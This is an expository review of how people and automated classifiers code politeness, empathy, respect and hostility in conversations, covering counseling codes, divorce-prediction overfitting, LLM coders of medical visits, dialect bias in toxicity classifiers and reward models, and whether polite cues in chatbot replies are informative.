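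In an invented session, Daniel says he drinks too much on weekends, but that it's the only time he sees his friends. The counselor asks what worries him about that, and he answers that he missed his daughter's soccer game because he was hung over. The counselor then makes three more remarks. A coder would classify the counselor's four utterances like this:

| Counselor's words | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
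| "What worries you about the weekends?" | Open question | Invites more than a yes, a no or a single fact |
| "Being there for her matters to you." | Complex reflection | Returns what Daniel said with some added meaning |
| "It took honesty to tell me that." | Affirmation | Credits him with a strength |
| "You should stay away from the bar on Saturdays." | Advice without permission | Tells him what to do without asking if he wants a suggestion |

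The coder also classifies what Daniel says. His regret about the game is change talk, which favors changing, and his remark about his friends is sustain talk, which favors carrying on as before. Researchers often count open questions, reflections and affirmations as consistent with the method and advice without permission as inconsistent, so three of this counselor's four utterances were consistent.

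That score would stay the same if the counselor had given the advice first, although Daniel might then have kept quiet about his daughter. It would also stay the same if the counselor praised every client's honesty in the same words. A coder listening to the recording would probably notice open sarcasm, but could hardly tell from one session that the praise was routine. And if Daniel had arrived drunk and reached for his car keys, the counselor would be right to tell him not to drive, with or without his permission.

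A shorter companion manual, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, combines counts with global ratings, including one for empathy. It also suggests two reflections for every question as a sign of good practice. Its developers based that threshold on expert opinion, so reaching it means a counselor has met a professional standard but doesn't show that her clients will drink less.

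### From counselors' acts to clients' behavior

The theory behind the counts is that consistent acts bring out change talk, which leads to change. Magill and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, which pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counts of consistent acts correlated with counts of change talk at 0.55, but they also correlated at 0.40 with sustain talk, which the counselor is trying not to encourage.

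Session length probably explains much of this pattern, because longer conversations contain more of almost everything. Using proportions instead of counts reduces that problem. The share of a counselor's acts that were consistent correlated at only 0.11 with the share of the client's relevant speech that was change talk. The share of change talk correlated at −0.16 with later risky behavior such as drinking. If counselors' acts affected behavior only through change talk, the correlation between consistent acts and the behavior they are meant to reduce would be about 0.11 × −0.16 = −0.02.

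Even the 0.11 may not be entirely due to the counselor. A client who arrives determined to stop drinking offers more reasons for change, which gives the counselor more to reflect. When Magill and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of client speech separately, sustain talk (arguments against changing) was weakly correlated with worse outcomes, at 0.19, and change talk (arguments for changing) had no reliable relation to outcomes.

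Global ratings did not clearly predict outcomes better than counts did. The same meta-analysis found no support for the idea that counselors' overall empathy and collaborative attitude lead to change through a similar process. But *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (Elliott et al., 2018) found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome across 82 samples and 6,138 clients in many kinds of therapy. Many of those ratings came from the clients, who may find a therapist more empathic because they are getting better. Studies of motivational interviewing also tend to use trained and supervised counselors, who may differ too little in empathy for it to predict much. A fair comparison would have one group of coders count acts and another rate the same sessions, then test how well each measure predicts the same later outcome.

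### The same act in a marriage

*Observation of Couple Conflicts* (Heyman, 2001) reviews research in which couples discuss one or two disagreements on camera for 10 to 15 minutes each. Coders then classify what each partner does. Across coding systems and countries, unhappy partners were more hostile, more likely to answer hostility with hostility, and less positive than happy ones. In one experiment, researchers asked couples to act happier or unhappier than they were, and observers could still tell the happy couples from the unhappy ones.

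Counselors learn to make frequent use of reflections such as "You're feeling unappreciated." But Heyman reports that happy partners do not naturally paraphrase each other or reflect each other's feelings during a conflict. In another study, couples, especially happier ones, did listen this way when discussing their vulnerabilities. A program that learned to reward reflections in counseling would therefore judge arguments between spouses poorly.

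Partners can also respond differently to the same coded act. In a pattern Heyman describes, unhappy people notice mostly their partner's negative behavior and interpret even neutral or positive acts as negative. A coder might record a remark as friendly when the listener took it as an insult. For this reason, Heyman treats observers' codes as a useful addition to the partners' own reports.

It's also unclear how much one recorded argument reveals about a couple, even when it is coded accurately. When researchers filmed 14 couples twice, a week apart, lasting differences between couples accounted for 36 percent of the variation in positive behavior, and week-to-week changes that differed between couples accounted for 46 percent. For negative behavior, the figures were 44 and 26 percent. Heyman suggests that one observation may be like a single item on a questionnaire, which is usually much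 less reliable than a whole scale.

### Equations fitted after the divorces

John Gottman, a psychologist at the University of Washington, became famous for predicting divorce from short recordings. For a 1998 study, his team filmed 57 newlywed couples discussing a disagreement for 15 minutes and coded behaviors such as criticism, defensiveness and contempt. The team reported that the codes could predict with 83 percent accuracy which couples would be divorced three to six years later.

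According to Slate's *Can Dr. John Gottman Really Predict the Success of a Marriage*, the team already knew the couples' outcomes and used a computer to find the equation that best separated the groups, rather than sorting the couples in advance and waiting to see who divorced. Fairbanks, in *Love in the Age of Big Data*, describes the same order of events in Gottman's wider research with Robert Levenson. Their abstract for *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) calls the model "post hoc" and puts "predict" in quotation marks. The sample consisted only of the 21 couples, out of 79, who had already divorced. Joseph (2002) was less careful in a university magazine article, *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail*, writing that the two men said they could predict which couples would divorce and when.

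The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) attributes the highest figure, 94 percent, to spouses' "global perceptions" of each other and of their marriage, which researchers drew from an interview. The study covered 56 couples over three years. Even if the figure were sound, it would support a holistic measure more than a count of hostile acts.

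The Gottman Institute, which Gottman co-founded, defends the 94 percent by calculating the odds of picking out all seven couples who divorced by chance, which it puts at about four in a billion. The calculation would be compelling if the team had named seven couples beforehand. It doesn't apply to an equation that a computer adjusted until it fitted the known divorces. (Predicting that all 56 couples would stay together would have been right 88 percent of the time.)

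The problem with such equations is overfitting, in which a formula captures accidents of the sample as well as patterns that recur elsewhere. Suppose a researcher has ten couples, five of whom divorced, and 20 "cues" that are really coin tosses. The researcher can read heads as a sign of divorce or of stability, whichever fits better. The chance that at least one of the 20 cues classifies eight or more of the ten couples correctly is about 90 percent. With new couples, that cue would be right half the time.

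Combining cues makes matters worse. *Description, prediction and causation* recounts a demonstration in which a researcher generated 51 unrelated random variables for 100 cases and used 50 of them to "predict" the other. The equation seemed to explain 60 percent of the variation, although the true figure was zero. Keeping only the four best predictors still gave 18 percent, with a very small p-value. For a standard linear equation, the share that p worthless predictors will appear to explain in n cases is, on average,

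p / (n − 1)

In a regression with 100 cases, 50 predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain, on average, 50/99, or about 51 percent, of its variance by chance. With 57 couples, ten such predictors would explain 18 percent, equivalent to a correlation of 0.42. That is higher than many of the real correlations between cues and judgments in psychology.

The remedy is cross-validation, which means testing an equation on cases that were not used to fit it. In *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001), Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep fitted an equation that appeared to predict divorce well, but its accuracy fell sharply in a fresh sample. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* reports a similar result for SCAN, a method for detecting lies from features that people code by hand in written statements. An equation fitted to all the statements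 appeared to separate lies from truths. When the researchers repeatedly fitted it to all but one statement and tested it on the one left out, it did no better than chance.

Gottman's defenders reasonably point to replication. The Gottman Institute says that his divorce findings are among the most replicated in family research, and names another group that repeated some of them. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* acknowledges that few individual studies have been cross-validated, but finds enough replication across studies to have confidence in some of the risk factors. Hostility may accompany divorce in study after study, but the accuracy of any one equation remains unknown because, according to Slate, each of Gottman's papers fitted a new one.

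Knowing that a risk factor is real is also not enough to identify the couples who will divorce. Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2* gives a hypothetical case in which only 128 of the 296 couples predicted to divorce would do so. A company would repeat the mistake if it tried dozens of cues on 57 rated chatbot conversations and then advertised how well the best combination fitted those same conversations.

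### Language models as coders of medical visits

Human coding is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 91 primary care visits with 22 clinicians, made between 2002 and 2006. Human coders had divided each visit into three-minute slices and given each slice global ratings from 1 to 6 for qualities such as warmth, respect and dominance. They used the Roter Interaction Analysis System, a standard scheme for medical conversations.

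The ratings varied so little that the researchers reduced each to two categories. For most qualities, a slice counted as high if its rating was above the midpoint of 3.5. For negative states such as sadness, any sign counted. That left 20 signals, some for the clinician and some for the patient, in 508 usable slices.

The team gave three language models the transcripts and asked them to classify every signal. The team measured the models' agreement with the coders by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of high slices and the share of low slices that a model classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama 3.1, prompted with a few examples, did best of the three, averaging 0.588. The team also trained a smaller model, BERT, separately for each of the 17 signals with enough examples, and tested it on slices it had not been trained on. On those 17 signals, BERT averaged 0.753 and Llama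 averaged 0.578.

| Signal | BERT, trained on the coders' labels | Llama, given a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's interactivity | 0.856 | 0.539 |
| Clinician's warmth | 0.842 | 0.545 |
| Clinician's empathy | 0.785 | 0.623 |
| Clinician's respect | 0.518 | 0.512 |
| Patient's sadness | 0.644 | 0.686 |
| Patient's nervousness | 0.600 | 0.726 |
| Clinician's irritation | Too few examples | 0.947 |

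The high figure for irritation means little, because coders noted an irritated clinician in only about two of the 508 slices. The result for respect is more worrying, because respect is the signal closest to appropriateness and both models were near chance on it. Coders rated clinicians' respect as high in fewer than 5 percent of slices, so the models had few examples of high respect to learn from.

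BERT's results suggest that transcripts contain much of what coders respond to, at least for warmth and interactivity. Llama's results are weaker evidence of what language models can do now, because the researchers ran a compressed version of a 2024 model on their own computers to protect patients' privacy. The other two models were far smaller.

The team did not repeat the test with sound or video added, so the study can't show which signals are lost without them. An earlier study of the same collection of visits used features of sound and turn-taking, and could model only dominance, interactivity, engagement and warmth. These are also the four clinician signals that BERT classified best from text, so the words and the sound may carry much of the same information about them.

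Bedmutha and colleagues also read the 50 slices that were hardest for the models. In some, a clinician was examining a patient and said little beyond brief instructions. A clinician can say "Lift your arm" gently or brusquely, and the transcript is the same either way. In others, clinicians reassured anxious patients, or patients were frustrated with themselves or with earlier care.

Polite words such as "thanks" and "please" made up an average of 3.5 percent of the words in the easiest slices and 0.6 percent in the hardest. The researchers take this and similar differences as evidence that the models rely partly on such phrases. If so, a language model asked for a holistic judgment could still be relying largely on surface cues. But slices with more polite words may be easier for other reasons, such as having a simpler mood. Removing the polite words and running the models again would test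 this more directly.

The coders had no formal written guide to the signals. They learned the task from earlier coders until they agreed well enough, so the meaning of "warmth" may have drifted over time. They rated clinicians as warm in 53 percent of slices with White patients and 34 percent of slices with other patients. This gap may reflect differences in how the clinicians behaved, how the coders judged them, or both.

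For six signals, Llama's share of high ratings also differed between White and non-White patients by more than a common fairness rule allows. One was patients' dominance, which the coders rated high in 29 percent of slices with White patients and 15 percent of slices with non-White patients, so a model that agreed perfectly with the coders would also have broken the rule. The study had only 17 non-White patients, too few to determine whether the coders or the model were biased.

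### When a manual moves to a new setting

A coding manual that works for people may not work for a program. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to detect nine behaviors, such as repetition and empathy, in 1,634 chatbot replies. The instructions written for human coders confused it, and the examples meant to help people made it less accurate. They rewrote the instructions, but ChatGPT still did worse than human coders. Stretching the definitions accounted for 14 percent of the errors they examined. Kumar and colleagues' results for empathy suggest that later models follow such definitions much better.

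A program can also apply one setting's definition in another. Finch and colleagues tested a classifier trained on Reddit exchanges that people had coded for three ways of expressing empathy. They counted a reply as empathetic if it showed even a weak form of any of the three. Human coders labeled 618 of the chatbot replies empathetic, while the classifier labeled 1,343. One of the three ways is asking about someone's experiences, which can support a person who has just described a personal crisis, but a question like "Do you want a dog?" in small talk about pets usually just continues the conversation.

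## Word-level markers of politeness, respect and hostility

The classifier that counted small talk about dogs as empathy was trained on text that people had labeled. Researchers have built many such text classifiers to score politeness, respect and hostility. The older ones rely heavily on markers, which are words or phrases that tend to accompany one of those qualities. These surface cues include thanks, apologies, titles such as "sir", hedges such as "I think", and "you" at the start of a sentence.

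### From markers to a score

The simplest scoring program uses a word list. It adds a point for each polite word and perhaps subtracts one for each rude word. A trained classifier learns how much each marker should count from examples that people have rated. A common type starts with a linear formula, like those in the lens model:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is 1 if the text contains that marker and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the marker's weight, and b is a starting value. The classifier then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

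score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

During training, a program adjusts b and the weights until the scores fit the human ratings as well as possible. Suppose the resulting weights are 1.5 for thanks, 0.6 for a greeting, 0.8 for "could you", 0.7 for "please" in the middle of a sentence and −0.5 for "please" at the start, and b is −0.2. "Thanks for your help. Could you please check the date?" then has a sum of 2.8 and a score of 0.94, while "Please check the date" has a sum of −0.7 and a score of 0.33. The bank chatbot's reply to the widow contains a greeting, thanks and a sentence that starts with "Please". Its sum is 1.4 and its score is 0.80, so this classifier would rate it as polite.

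Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, took many of their markers from Brown and Levinson's theory and tested them on requests between users of Wikipedia and of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They collected ratings for 10,957 requests, each two sentences long. Five people in the United States imagined that a coworker had emailed the request and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The team put the ratings on a common scale with an average of 0, where positive scores mean polite. These are the results for nine of the 20 markers they studied in the Wikipedia requests:

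| Marker | Example | Average politeness | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | 0.09 | 27% |
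| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |

"Please" is associated with politeness in the middle of a sentence and with impoliteness at the start. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues explain that in the middle it combines easily with indirect forms such as "could you", whereas at the start it usually introduces a direct instruction and can seem insincere. But their example of "please" at the start is also a rebuke, and raters may have disliked the rebuke more than the position of the word. Showing raters the same request with "please" in different places would separate the two explanations. If rebukes are the cause, a classifier that penalizes the position will underrate the politeness of a chatbot reply such as "Please take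 your time."

The team then tested whether a classifier could tell the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. Random guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, three new people rated each request. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Requests tested | Classifier trained on the same site | Classifier trained on the other site | New human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
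| Wikipedia | 83.8 | 75.4 | 86.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 78.2 | 67.5 | 80.9 |

When trained and tested on the same site, either Wikipedia or Stack Exchange, the classifier came within three points of the human raters' accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points when it was tested on the other site, even though volunteers write to each other in English on both. A bank's customers probably differ more from Wikipedia editors than Stack Exchange users do.

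The classifier and the raters also had an easy task, because the team left out the middle half of the requests. All five original raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 37 to 62 percent of requests in the outer quarters, but for only 3 to 8 percent in the middle quarters. A monitor has to score the middle requests too, and near-human accuracy on the extremes doesn't show how accurately it will score them.

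### Respect in police stops

*Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) applied similar markers to police traffic stops, where the stakes are higher. The study used transcripts of body-camera recordings from 981 stops in Oakland, California, which contained 36,738 usable utterances by 245 officers. At least ten people rated each of 414 of these utterances for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. The raters read the driver's preceding words but did not know the driver's race.

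The five ratings overlapped so much that the team reduced them to two dimensions, Respect and Formality. It then used a linear formula to predict the Respect scores from counts of features in each utterance. Apologies, thanks, reassurance ("no problem") and concern for the driver's safety ("drive safe") raised the predicted score. Informal titles ("my man") and stumbles ("that- that's") lowered it.

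The formula accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in Respect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. Its root-mean-square error was 0.840, compared with 0.842 for an average rater relative to the other raters. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the formula agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is correct, but a single rater is an easy standard to match. The 26 percent and 0.840 figures imply that giving every utterance the average score would have produced an error of roughly 1, so the formula improved on that only modestly. For Formality, it did worse than an average rater, with an error of 0.882 compared with 0.764.

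A formula this rough can still compare groups, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of utterances. Voigt and colleagues found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, after adjusting for factors including the driver's age and gender, the officer's race and the outcome of the stop. The standardized difference was small (0.05, 95% CI 0.03 to 0.08).

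However, errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to race. If officers said "my man" mostly to Black drivers, and those drivers found it friendly, the formula would exaggerate the gap. Two results count against this possibility. The human raters also found the officers less respectful toward Black drivers, and Formality did not differ by race, though it probably would have if officers had simply been more casual with Black drivers. But the raters were not the drivers, and they read the officers' words without hearing their tone. The study is good evidence about a police department's average conduct, but a supervisor could not fairly use the formula to discipline an officer for one remark.

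### Civil openings that end in attacks

Markers might also warn of bad conduct before it happens. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors that began civilly. Half ended in a personal attack, and the team paired each of these with one from the same page that stayed civil, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning which topics make people angrier.

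The team searched only the opening comment and the first reply for politeness markers and for types of opening, such as an offer to work together. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in openings that led to attacks, while greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in discussions that stayed civil.

The test was to pick which discussion in a pair would end in an attack. The politeness markers alone gave 60.5 percent accuracy, and adding the types of opening raised this to 61.6 percent. Adding the score from a separate toxicity classifier raised it to 64.9 percent. Human volunteers reached 72 percent by majority vote of three, but they judged only 100 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 81 percent, so it's unclear how much better they were than the automated methods.

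On a real site, even 65 percent accuracy would produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 discussions end in an attack, a classifier that correctly classifies 65 percent of each kind would flag six or seven of those 10 and about 347 of the 990 that stay civil.

Newer models are only slightly better than older ones. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum. Only the large language models exceeded 70 percent accuracy. The best, Gemma2, reached 71.0 percent and raised false alarms in 34 percent of the civil discussions. Versions of the leading models that couldn't use the earlier conversation were at most 2.5 points less accurate. The earlier conversation helped more with withdrawing a false alarm after a discussion had calmed down.

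People seem to make better use of how a conversation is developing. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read discussions from the same forum one comment at a time and decide after each whether to raise an alarm. In the second of two main rounds, the volunteers were about 70 percent accurate, similar to the best model. They raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2 percent for the model, but missed 44 percent of the attacks.

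On average, the volunteers raised alarms when the model's estimate of the risk was 0.61, while the model raised them at 0.72, so the volunteers were not simply waiting for more hostile language. But the estimated risk fell immediately after 61 percent of the model's alarms and only 24 percent of the volunteers'. The volunteers apparently recognized that some tense moments would pass. When Kim and colleagues had the model simulate possible next replies before raising an alarm, it raised substantially fewer false alarms and was no less accurate.

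### When a marker identifies the speaker's group

Hostility classifiers can also be unfair to people whose ordinary speech contains words the classifiers associate with abuse. Much of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar and vocabulary.

Suppose annotators who don't know a dialect that uses "finna" (about to) wrongly mark 30 of 100 harmless messages containing the word as rude, but only 10 of 100 harmless messages without it. A classifier trained on their labels will give "finna" a positive weight for rudeness, because the word predicts the label. It will then score "I'm finna make dinner" as ruder than "I'm about to make dinner". Removing "finna" from the classifier's inputs may not help, since other features of the dialect can take its place.

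Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets likely to be in African American English (AAE) were more often labeled offensive or abusive in two widely used collections. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in white-aligned English.

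The same classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE tweets, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent. Both results are possible because annotators had labeled at least 87 percent of the AAE tweets offensive, as the figures imply, so a classifier could be right about most of them by flagging nearly everything. The collection also began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, so its tweets were not typical of AAE.

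Sap and colleagues also tested phrases with the same meaning on Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95 percent, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

To test whether the labels were part of the problem, Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets. They told some annotators each tweet's likely dialect and asked them to consider it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how offensive tweets in African American English could be to anyone was 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it. Knowing the dialect probably helped some annotators understand the tweets, but the researchers note that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

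*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reported similar bias in classifiers trained on five collections. Developers can reduce this bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier to detect toxic sentences while relying less on features that indicate AAE. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAE with little effect on hate speech detection. But not every widely used model has such a correction. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

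Large language models can show the bias without flagging any particular word as toxic. In an experiment in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), models made hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. They suggested less prestigious jobs for AAE speakers and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), those models, including GPT-4, described African Americans more positively when a prompt named their race. A developer who tested only for prejudice against named groups would have missed this bias.

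Dialect can also affect reward models, which developers train to predict approval and then use to train other models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies to the same prompt. When software translated the prompts and replies into African American English, the models' accuracy at picking the better reply fell by an average of four points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 also scored the original replies higher than the translations.

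That preference may partly reflect awkward translation. When people had written both versions, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the AAE version, and two showed no significant preference. The human-written texts had no prompts, which may have affected the scores, so how strongly the models react to natural AAE remains unclear from both results.

Some models still showed this bias in 2026. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models favored standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. Grammatical features, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. A word list might miss such a pattern, but a model that processes whole sentences can learn to penalize it. The six models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

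### Word lists, trained classifiers and LLMs

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compared methods on three tasks: finding expressions of resilience in tweets, finding empathy in sentences from companies' earnings calls, and classifying financial news as positive or negative. The LSTM and BERT classifiers learned from labeled examples, but BERT had first learned from a large amount of other text. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level.

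| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Positive or negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best word list tested | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| LSTM classifier | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT classifier | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), without further training | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, without further training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Word lists did worst on every task. GPT-4o was slightly better than BERT for empathy, but BERT was better for resilience. The smaller Llama model did worse than even the LSTM classifier on resilience, so knowing that a monitor is LLM-based tells us little about its accuracy.

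GPT-4o was also the most consistent method. The evaluation divided the texts into quarters, from the most unusual to the most typical, and scored each method on each quarter. For empathy, the standard deviation across quarters was 3 percent of the average score for GPT-4o, 7 percent for BERT and 27 to 29 percent for the word lists. On average, GPT-4o's rates of positive labels also differed less by writers' race than the other methods' rates did, although equal rates don't guarantee equal accuracy.

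*Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* concludes that LLMs can validly code psychological text if researchers check their validity for the task. Finding empathy in an earnings call may have little in common with judging a reply to a widow, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

The models have an advantage over word lists because they process words in combination. A model can learn that "not kind" isn't praise, or that "please" can open a rebuke. But the evaluation used short texts, so it didn't test whether the models can interpret a whole conversation or the situation around it. In Tran and colleagues' forecasting test, including the earlier conversation improved accuracy only slightly.

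A harder test uses harmful and harmless messages that look alike. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems on hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and on harmless ones that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. (Two of the three work for Tuteliq, a company that makes safety-detection systems.) Native speakers had written or checked the statements. The scores show how well each system ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones:

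| System | English | Dutch | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

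The word list did no better than chance because hateful and harmless statements contained many of the same words. The three language models did much better in English and Dutch, so they must have used more than isolated words. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, they stayed close to chance, and the larger models were not much better. A company that tested a monitor only in English would overestimate how well it protects customers who write in Arabic or romanized Hindi.

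A model can also rank statements well and still make poor decisions about which to flag. At its usual threshold, PolyGuard missed 0.7 percent of the hateful English statements but flagged 60.7 percent of the harmless ones. The smallest model flagged 52 percent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. However, developers designed these models to screen requests to chatbots, so this test was outside their intended use.

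### Polite insults, indirect refusals and sarcasm

A remark can be ambiguous even to someone who understands every word. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM judge that classified remarks as blunt, friendly, deferential or indirect. It matched human labels on 91 percent of 43 remarks from a social game, but on only 70 percent of 135 pieces of feedback on things like recitals and presentations. In the feedback, it recognized all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 indirect ones.

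Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the judges knew. The people who labeled the feedback had been told the speaker's real opinion, so they could recognize "It was interesting" as veiled criticism, while the LLM judge had only the words. A more capable model might guess better, but it would still need some evidence of what the speaker thought.

Sabadin and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if an older brother sends it while planning a surprise present. No weighting of the words can distinguish the two cases, so a monitor needs information about who is writing to whom.

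Refusals vary by culture as well as by situation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct refusals because they seem impolite. "No, we can't do that" might seem clear to an English-speaking customer but rude to a Korean-speaking one. A program that looks for agreement will misread an indirect refusal, such as "We will certainly consider it" when it means no. In the same evaluation, which covered safety more broadly, an LLM judge's labels differed from human labels by more than 5 percent in six of ten languages.

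A classifier trained on human requests could overrate the politeness of a chatbot that hedges where a tactful person would not. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely heavily on hedging and other ways of seeming less intrusive, even where people prefer to build rapport, for example with a compliment.

Sarcasm often turns a polite marker into an insult, as when a customer writes "Thank you so much for your help" after a chatbot's third wrong answer. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes LLMs as the leading sarcasm detectors, but sensitive to the wording of prompts and weak on cultural nuance. *MuVaC* (2026), however, found that LLMs without special training did much worse than specialized systems on sarcasm in recorded dialogue, and attributes this to the LLMs receiving no tone of voice. Newer models may do better than those it tested, which included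 Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but any monitor that reads only a transcript also lacks tone of voice.

Some signs of sarcasm remain in writing, but only readers who know the community can recognize them. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian speakers often signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, which existing sarcasm tests don't capture. A monitor that misses this signal may classify sarcastic praise as sincere. If it learns to treat Pidgin itself as a sign of sarcasm, it will misjudge people who use Pidgin sincerely, much as toxicity classifiers misjudged speakers of AAE.

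## Cues in conversations with AI systems

Most of the evidence on what thanks, smiles and pauses mean comes from interactions between people. There are reasons to doubt that it applies to interactions with AI systems, and only a few studies have checked.

### What a thank-you costs

In people, a cue often carries information because it takes effort or reveals a state that is hard to fake. A nurse who asks after a patient's daughter at the end of a double shift has been paying attention. A clerk whose voice tightens has probably lost patience, whatever words he chooses. A language model can write thanks, apologies and concern in every reply at almost no cost. This suggests an argument against counting such cues in an AI system's conversations:

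1. A cue is evidence of good conduct only if it is more common when the conduct is good than when it is bad.
2. Between people, that difference exists largely because the cue takes effort or reveals a state, so inattentive or irritated speakers produce it less often.
3. A model faces no such cost, and can produce the cue equally often whether or not the rest of its reply suits the user.
4. So the cue will be about as common in a model's bad conversations as in its good ones, and counting it will not tell them apart.

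Suppose a bank's clerks handle 200 conversations, half of them well, and apologize for the customer's trouble in 60 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. Of the 80 conversations with an apology, 75 percent went well, so an apology is useful evidence of a good conversation. If a chatbot apologizes in 95 of 100 good conversations and 95 of 100 bad ones, 50 percent of its conversations with an apology went well, the same share as among all its conversations.

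The third premise is the weakest, because it describes what a model can do rather than what it does. If a chatbot apologizes mainly after users complain, the number of apologies would still be informative, but a higher number would suggest that the conversation had gone worse. The second premise is only partly true, since a cashier reciting a script spends little effort on each customer. The argument applies best to conversations with a single system, since two chatbots may differ in how often they acknowledge bad news because one developer took more care than the other.

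A different reply is that recipients may value the words whatever their source. On this view, acknowledging a death is part of treating a widow decently, whether or not there is any feeling or understanding behind it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a research tradition called *Computers Are Social Actors*, which holds that people tend to apply social rules to computers even when they know that no person is there. Users' comments in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of empathy in longer conversations with an AI agent, fit this view. One participant found it helpful that the agent said it could understand their anxiety before giving advice. Another rated a reply "Very poor" because the agent was "jumping to solutions right away".

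Users' bluntness toward chatbots doesn't show that they would accept bluntness in return. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found politeness and similar markers in 16.2 percent of users' instructions in 2023 and 10.9 percent in 2025, and argues that a chatbot has no face for a blunt request to threaten. But users do have face, so someone who never says "please" to a chatbot may still mind being told bluntly that a loan application has failed.

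### The same sympathy in every reply

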